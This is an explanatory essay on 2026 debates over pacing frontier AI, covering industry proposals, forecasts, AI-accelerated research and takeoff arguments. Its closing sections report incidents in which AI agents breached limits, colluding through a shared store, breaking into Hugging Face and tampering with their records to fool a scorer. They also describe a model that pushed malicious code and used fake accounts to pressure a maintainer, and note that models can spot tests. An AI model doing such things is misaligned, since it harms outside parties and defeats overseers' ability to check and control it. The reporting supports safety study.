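In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. The statement warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, so that the option would exist,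 but it didn't ask anyone to slow down. This modest request helps explain why people who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary signed it. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

In early September Jacob Coxon, a leading researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC there was a strong chance that "we could all die in the immediate future" at the current rate of progress, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides AI's contribution to its own development, he gave the Hugging Face break-in as a reason. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

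1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

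Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone, and a White House accord later encouraged other companies to do something similar. Evaluators don't slow development by themselves, but they could show each company whether its rivals are keeping their promises to slow down. Without that information, a company has little reason to keep its own promise. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals the same day, while Zuckerberg and Huang objected.

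### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but Amodei announced on 30 November that it would wait until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he says that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

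The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group uses a computer model of AI progress in which AI systems gradually take over the research that produces their successors. It runs the model with and without a given measure, under a wide range of assumptions, and reports the median difference in when certain abilities arrive. Here, one pretraining run starts late, but Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff and its models keep improving their methods, so the run that starts in January should produce a better model than a run in November would have. On these figures, the company recovers about 94 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

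The same model gives a better result for Amodei's proposed waiting period before a stronger AI system may help build its successor. If companies adopted a period of 60 to 90 days in January 2027 and applied it to every improvement, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Even Anthropic's experimental 14 days would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout. A waiting period interrupts the process by which AI improves AI with each new system, whereas the pretraining delay happens only once. These figures are very uncertain because they depend on how much AI speeds up research.

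The estimate also measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks of security work might prevent the theft of a model, which would be useful even if it delayed no capabilities. But a company that wants to slow progress, not just prepare for it, would have to slow research as well as training. Lifland therefore prefers a cap on the computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei would instead block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which requires someone to judge whether the improvements are good enough.

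### Surveillance

Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, said on a panel with Hendrycks that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". AI is software, and anyone with enough chips can train it in private. Governments would need the power to find out who owned the chips and how they were being used, and they might keep that power long after the reason for it had gone.

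Supporters of a treaty reply that inspectors would watch data centres, not people's laptops. A frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and governments already keep inspectors in nuclear power stations and meat plants. This is a good answer for large training runs, but it doesn't cover the research ban, which would have officials track what scientists work on and punish them for publishing certain ideas. Scher and colleagues concede that such a ban is normally a bad idea. They also concede that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and that monitoring them would be morally undesirable even if it were possible. So Hodak's objection gets stronger the longer governments wait, and it applies more to a decades-long ban than to a short pause or pacing.

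Scher and colleagues also argue that the present course threatens freedom more than a ban would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Opponents of a ban could accept this and still prefer laws that limit those people's power.

### China

Donald Trump rejected the September calls because he thinks slowing down would let China catch up. TechRadar quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Anthropic itself makes a more careful version of this argument in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, saying that democracies must lead in AI because the countries that lead can shape its rules and norms. A slowdown that binds only careful countries would give that influence to other countries, and might not make anyone safer.

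The argument is strong against a long halt by one country and much weaker against a shared one. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that someone slows down only if they believe "the other guy" will too. He compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually became serious enough for rivals to discuss limits. Verification matters because it would mean neither side had to trust the other. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions short of a halt, and that it has other ways to hold China back.

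In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials see these measures as the real purpose of his slowdown plan. Two days after the essay appeared, Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper global AI governance (Xinhua, 2026, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*). He called for "open and inclusive development" instead.

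Beijing has an obvious interest in dismissing a plan that would deny it chips, but the complaint has some force. Amodei wants to slow down without losing the American lead, so China would have to agree to stay behind. The draft treaty offers China better terms, giving it the same veto as the United States and ending the American lead, though that would make it harder to win support in Washington. An essay from the Toda Peace Institute, a research body, similarly argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on this scale and wants the United Nations to organise verification. The two governments have at least begun to talk. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline helps after something has gone wrong and doesn't limit what either country builds.

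### Lost benefits and the use of the time

Every form of restraint delays some benefits, and people whom those benefits might have saved will die in the meantime. Supporters answer that much of what people want from AI doesn't require a stronger general system. The treaty exempts medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and Hendrycks says that leading companies other than Google assign hardly any staff to healthcare, because their revenue comes from coding. But the exempted technologies can't replace everything a safe superintelligence might discover, and Scher and colleagues count the lost benefits as a real drawback.

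A pause is easier to justify if there is a use for the time. Hendrycks wants companies to spend a pause making existing models more reliable and helping to repair critical infrastructure. Amodei wants to study the misbehaviour of today's models and give the public time to decide how society should use AI. Scher and colleagues think five years might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough, partly because governments would also need time to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power. They reject the suggestion that AI could finish the alignment research during a short pause, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be too dangerous to trust with it.

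A long ban could limit alignment research. If Amodei is right that researchers learned little about alignment from the models of 2023, they may also learn little about superintelligence from the models of 2026. Under a ban, they could refine their theories and test them on existing systems, but they could not find out whether their methods worked on stronger ones. To learn that, someone would eventually have to train a slightly stronger model, so even a successful ban would probably end in some form of pacing.

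### Antitrust law

Companies that want to slow down together face a legal obstacle in the United States. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed, largely through the public exchange on 12 September, to slow development, and that this reduced the value of subscriptions (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the July statement as evidence. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

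American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain competition but allows companies to reach similar decisions independently. The plaintiffs would therefore have to show that praising a rival's essay amounted to an agreement. Even a weak case could discourage companies from discussing dates, computing limits or release plans, details that a real slowdown requires. The suit threatens Amodei's second step but not the first. He had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one, while Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant the exemption.

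A law that imposed the same limits on every company would avoid the problem, since no company would have to make a deal with its rivals. It would also answer Dave Karpf, who asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down at the same rate keeps its lead. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection because they would let the government block models, including Anthropic's own. Several bills before Congress would do the same.

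## How soon it comes and how much warning there will be

Congress may have years or only months to pass such a law, depending on when superhuman AI arrives. Since 2016, survey groups have asked AI researchers when they expect it, and the predicted dates have been unstable and mostly too late.

### What experts forecast

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys. In 2016 it asked authors from two leading conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061. When AI Impacts asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2138, even though an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Respondents also predicted later dates when they were given a year and asked for a probability than when they were given a probability and asked for a year.

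Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to be able to do every task by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers put the date at 2047, with a 10 per cent chance by 2027. These estimates are no basis for a schedule, because they shift by 77 years with the wording of the question and moved by 13 years between the two surveys. The surveys are still useful as a record of what the profession expected.

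In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included narrower questions it could score. About half of the 169 participants were specialists and half were superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI won gold in July 2025. Across four such questions about AI, the superforecasters gave the actual result an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists gave it 24.6 per cent. The institute found no link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of the risk of extinction, so the scores can't be used to decide whose view of the danger to trust.

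In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scores a later set of forecasts, including his own from the institute's expert panel. He had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, very hard problems with known answers, at the end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most people lower | 94% by September 2026 |
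| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest, at the end of 2026 | Todd 23%, most people lower | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Researchers' median about 2054, Todd 7% by the end of 2027 | September 2026 |

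The researchers' date in the last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people. The event happened 21 months after the survey, 28 years earlier than they predicted. Superforecasters and the general public were the furthest off. Specialists did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd thinks company heads were slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

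He gives two reasons for his own misses. Progress sped up in 2024, and he half expected it to return to the earlier trend. He also misread the scale, because on many benchmarks a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from AI Forecast Ledger, tracks the most prominent predictions and gives a less flattering record. By August it had settled five. The forecast of the Olympiad gold medal was right, and the other four were too early. Hinton had predicted that radiologists would be obsolete, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei that AI would soon write 90 per cent of code. Anthropic reached that level by September 2026, about 18 months after Amodei spoke.

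The two records conflict less than they seem to, because Todd's misses are mostly about test scores and the Ledger's are mostly about changes at work. Forecasters can ask only questions whose answers can later be checked, which favours the kind of task AI learns fastest. When Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, they still fell short. The test-score misses also aren't independent, since the same advances raised scores in both mathematics and programming. Revenue shows that customers find AI worth paying for, but it is weak evidence of how close AI is to doing everything a person can do.

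### The length of tasks

AI models eventually score near the maximum on benchmarks, so METR, a research group that evaluates models, measures capability on a scale with no upper limit. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and time skilled people on them. They then run a model on the same tasks and fit a curve of how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). This means that the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person that long, though the model itself may need only minutes.

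According to besthub.dev's *Anthropic Warns*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about 1.5 hours in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours a year later. That is three doublings in 12 months, or one every four months. If this continues, models would manage tasks that take a month of human work (160 hours) in mid-2027 and a year of work (2,000 hours) in late summer 2028. If task length instead doubles every seven months, METR's original estimate of the longer trend, they would reach those lengths in spring 2028 and summer 2030.

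These dates depend on the 50 per cent threshold, and few employers would hand over a task that a model would fail half the time. Todd reports that at 80 per cent, the best model did not pass three hours until April 2026, though that was eight months earlier than most forecasters had expected. Code that passes a test may also be bad. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The measure is also reaching its limits, because timing people on tasks that take weeks is slow and expensive. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

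### What the pretraining losses show

On 22 November OpenAI published a measure that needs no tasks. In pretraining, a model predicts a text one token at a time. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that most other methods in AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He therefore wants companies to compare their losses and base shared safety limits on them.

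According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models typically gave the right token a probability of 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Small improvements in prediction evidently accompany large improvements in what a model can do.

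Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. From 2022 until February 2026, pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.70 to 0.68. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

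Such a sharp bend needs explaining, because each further cut in loss normally takes several times more computing power than the last. AI may now be doing much of the research. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, instead favours the explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. The earlier figures give this some support. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He mentions but doubts a suspicion that the bend is an artefact of measurement, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

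If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but if AI is responsible, it should keep falling at least as fast. The next two or three models ought to show which explanation is right.

Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's own falling curve in reply to OpenAI. It calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks of using it as a limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same loss still gain ability over time, about half as fast as the best open-weight models do overall. If so, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

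### AI doing AI research

In September Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its own research AI does. It said Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The share had been below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure as a way for outsiders to see how far AI is building its own successors.

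The rating worked as follows, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026):

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records and internal messages for July, and sorted them into 542 groups, 378 of them at the finest level.
2. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed.
3. A separate copy of Claude gave each one a level on a scale by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI) to 5 (AI works with nobody involved).

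"Leads" means level 4, where AI does most of the task from a general instruction and people supervise. More than 90 per cent of the work was at least a collaboration between AI and staff, and none of it reached level 5.

Claude was therefore grading itself, and Epoch's tests suggest that models tend to overrate their own work. This bias is less likely to explain the change from February, provided the grading stayed the same. The share of work done by AI also differs from the gain in speed. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

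To measure the speed directly, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they were before October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 from other ways of analysing the benchmarks. The central estimate is 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

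Readers can't check the most important step, which is crediting AI with Anthropic's speed-up. Anthropic removed METR's reasons for doing so, along with most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credits coding agents with that. Anthropic's speed-up came a year later and looks similar, so it may be the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in three of four measures. The exception was a test that gives models few attempts and no tools, and so resembles their training less.

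*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if METR is right about the cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. An AI's ability depends on computing power and software efficiency. Computing power grew no faster than before, so software alone had to produce the doubling, and must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If that matters as much as their labour, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in software, or four to nine times. Later discoveries are harder than early ones, so she puts today's figure at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

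Squaring makes the result sensitive to the starting estimate. If software used to supply half of all progress, a doubling of the overall pace implies that researchers work nine times as fast, but METR's lower estimate of 1.4 implies only about three times as fast. Cotra calls her figures very uncertain and adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Other forecasts from 2026 are later. In February, Thomas Kwa of METR used a simple model to estimate that 99 per cent of AI research would be automated in about 2032. The same month, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found the world moving at 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. At that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent. Mowshowitz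 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's ratings, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. The dates have moved closer during the year, though forecasters who recently predicted too slow a pace may overcorrect.

### Use lags behind ability

Outside the AI companies, much less has changed. AI helped with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.1 per cent of the world economy. Software is an exception. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

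This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, since they expect organisations to take decades to rearrange their work. But the figures would look much the same in the early years of a fast change, so they don't show that the lag will last decades. We also can't use them to predict when superhuman AI will exist, because AI companies can use new models in their own research immediately.

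If AI companies automate their own research while the rest of the economy adopts AI slowly, output and employment will look normal until very late. A government that waits for those statistics to change may get almost no warning.

### Gradual or sudden

The best-known argument that there will be warning comes from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. Because many companies compete to make useful systems, they will already have taken the easy gains, so no single discovery is likely to take a system from harmless to overwhelming. As a test of this view, he predicted that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within one year.

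Christiano expects large changes earlier than his opponents do, because weaker systems would already be transforming the economy, so the term "slow takeoff", which people often use for his view, is misleading. He predicts a series of intermediate systems whose failures people can study.

Yudkowsky long defended the opposite view, and his favourite evidence was evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same design, yet only humans have been to the Moon. He argued that a small change in an AI's design might likewise produce a huge change in what it can do. Christiano replied that evolution selected for survival, so the ability to build on other people's knowledge went largely unused until it happened to help with survival. AI companies, he argued, look for useful abilities all the time, so they would make such gains in smaller steps.

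Christiano and Yudkowsky made differing forecasts about one event whose outcome is now known. In 2021 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8 per cent, while Yudkowsky put it at 16 per cent or more. An AI did win gold by then, which favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. This is weak evidence. On this evidence alone, someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 67 per cent.

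The two sides also read the loss figures differently. OpenAI's curve bends but has no sudden drop, and a supporter of Christiano can point to the many models along it as evidence of gradual progress. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while the resulting abilities still surprise everyone who has to deal with them.

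### One try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's argument no longer depends on a sudden jump in capability. They divide the future into the time before an AI could take control if it tried and the time after. Safety methods can be tested only in the first period but have to work in the second, when a serious mistake would leave nobody to correct it. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test part by part on the ground but can't reach after launch. Careful teams have lost many probes this way.

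The argument holds no matter how gradually ability grows, because some system must still be the first that could succeed. A long series of weaker systems before it only gives people more to learn from.

In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but said they can still learn from earlier failures. He argued that researchers can make weaker models deceive, cheat or resist correction in the laboratory, and find out which methods stop them. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree about how much of what people learn from a system that can't take over still applies to one that can.

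The comparison with a space probe may overstate the difficulty, because a probe goes from the ground into space in a single step. If Christiano is right about gradual progress, developers will build several models between the present ones and the first that could take control, each a little stronger than the last. But the comparison also understates the difficulty, because a probe cannot detect that it is being tested on the ground. According to METR's notes, researchers who compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of ability found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test of its behaviour would break the link Christiano relies on.

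### What self-improvement does to the warning

Recursive self-improvement matters to both arguments because it could shorten the time developers have to correct failures. Suppose that, at the 2025 pace of progress, the first system that could cause a serious but recoverable disaster comes two years before the first that could take control. Suppose also that developers need six months to understand a failure, fix it and check the repair on a new model. They then have time for four rounds of correction. If progress doubles in speed, they have time for two. If it becomes ten times as fast, the two years shrink to about ten weeks, and they can't finish even one. The outcome is then the one Yudkowsky and Soares predict, even though capabilities never jump. Developers would keep all four rounds only if AI sped up correction as much as it sped up progress.

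Whether progress can become so fast depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of its ability doubles the amount of research it can do. Each doubling also needs more research than the last. If it needs k times as much, it takes k/2 times as long. With k at 1.5, a doubling that takes eight months is followed by one that takes six, then four and a half, and the total time never exceeds 32 months, however many doublings follow. With k at 3, the doublings take 8, 12 and then 18 months, so progress keeps slowing.

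The threshold changes if research also needs computing power for experiments. If computing power matters as much as labour and its supply is fixed, doubling the labour produces only about 1.4 times the progress. With k at 1.5, each doubling then takes about 6 per cent longer than the one before, so the same difficulty that led to an explosion now leads to a slight slowdown. In practice companies keep buying chips, which counteracts the slowdown. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

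Outsiders will have less warning than the companies. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that the pace never changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

### Evidence that would favour one side

Some observations in the next year or two would support Christiano. Forecasters might correctly predict which abilities appear as the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70. Anthropic's rate of progress might level off at twice its old value, as nostalgebraist's explanation implies, which would leave time for several more rounds of correction. The strongest evidence would be a method that researchers settled on before training a much stronger model and that then worked on that model unchanged, including in situations the model did not recognise as tests.

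Yudkowsky and Soares would have a stronger case if a model had a dangerous ability that its predecessor had shown no trace of, or if a safety method worked on every model until one gained a new way to act, and then failed completely. If progress sped up again during 2027 and AI was clearly responsible, there would be less time to correct mistakes, whether or not safety methods that work on weaker systems also work on stronger ones. Tests on weaker systems can show that a method is bad, but they can't prove that it will work on a system that could take control, however many it passes.

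An agreed warning sign may not settle the matter either. Anthropic's scaling policy has a threshold for AI that makes progress twice as fast, which is about as definite as such a sign can be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told investors this autumn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading the policy and METR's report, Cotra thinks the company has already met it.

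## Whether capable systems pursue aims of their own

Faster progress leaves less time to correct mistakes, and how much that matters depends on the kind of mistake. People who picture AI as a tool expect errors, where a system does something nobody wanted, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. People who picture it as an agent also expect systems to seek influence, evade limits and conceal their conduct. They base this on instrumental convergence and expect stronger systems to be better at all three.

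Harmful behaviour can't settle the dispute, because both sides predict it. Supporting the agent view requires evidence of a lasting goal, which a system keeps from task to task and pursues even at the expense of its current task. An agent that breaks into a server to pass a test may have no reason to do so once the test is over. If it kept its access after passing, or sought the same access while doing someone's accounts, that would be evidence of an aim of its own. Developers can deal with misconduct tied to a single task by repairing or ending that task, but a system with a lasting goal would have a reason to behave well until people stopped watching.

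### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved that way. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards off.

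OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all fetched software from one internal store, and some noticed they could leave messages there. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task asked the others for help. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But a paper about the benchmark had led them to conclude that a second check would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this check, although OpenAI had not set one up and the calculated flag would have passed.

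The attack grew out of this project. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day agents entered the company's servers, mostly in search of clues about the scoring. About 700 took part. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, as Fortune (2026) reports. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. (California later sued OpenAI over the attack.)

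METR had an AI model read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tag their reasons. An agent could have several.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
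| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same model labeled understanding the scorer as the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main reason for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully.

The 66 agents that sought infrastructure or credentials behaved as instrumental convergence predicts, since such things are useful for almost any purpose. But the purpose they wrote about was passing a test, and no aim in the table would clearly last beyond it. The experiments that agents ran for one another are harder to explain this way, because some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One with a large budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."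 It believed that seeing the calculated flag had already disqualified it and that it had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may fully explain these experiments.

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one continued anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it". One called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

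METR found plenty of deception by AI agents but little sign that they were plotting against their developers. In small and obvious trials, at least 20 per cent of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent managed it. In every case METR saw, the agent's stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but seldom about deceiving people, and even the clearest examples were weak.

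METR might have missed such a plot. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it did not point out that an agent had plainly been deceptive. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where noted.

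The agreed scope did not cover the most important questions here, which are whether the conduct was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the conduct. OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of the company's systems after 13 July, when the period METR covered ended. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and the training that produced those motives.

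### The attack on a software maintainer

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models two hacking challenges. It found that the models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts, according to the incident report that Willison quotes. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Claude Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them. Those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

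In the worst run, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It also tried to trick other people's AI coding assistants. The code was rejected, and AISI (2026) knows of no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched the cybersecurity safeguards off, and it admitted that its design choices had enabled the conduct "to some degree", according to The Record. Anthropic did not attribute the episode to the set-up alone. It found severe overreach and dishonesty, according to Arghire (2026) in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*.

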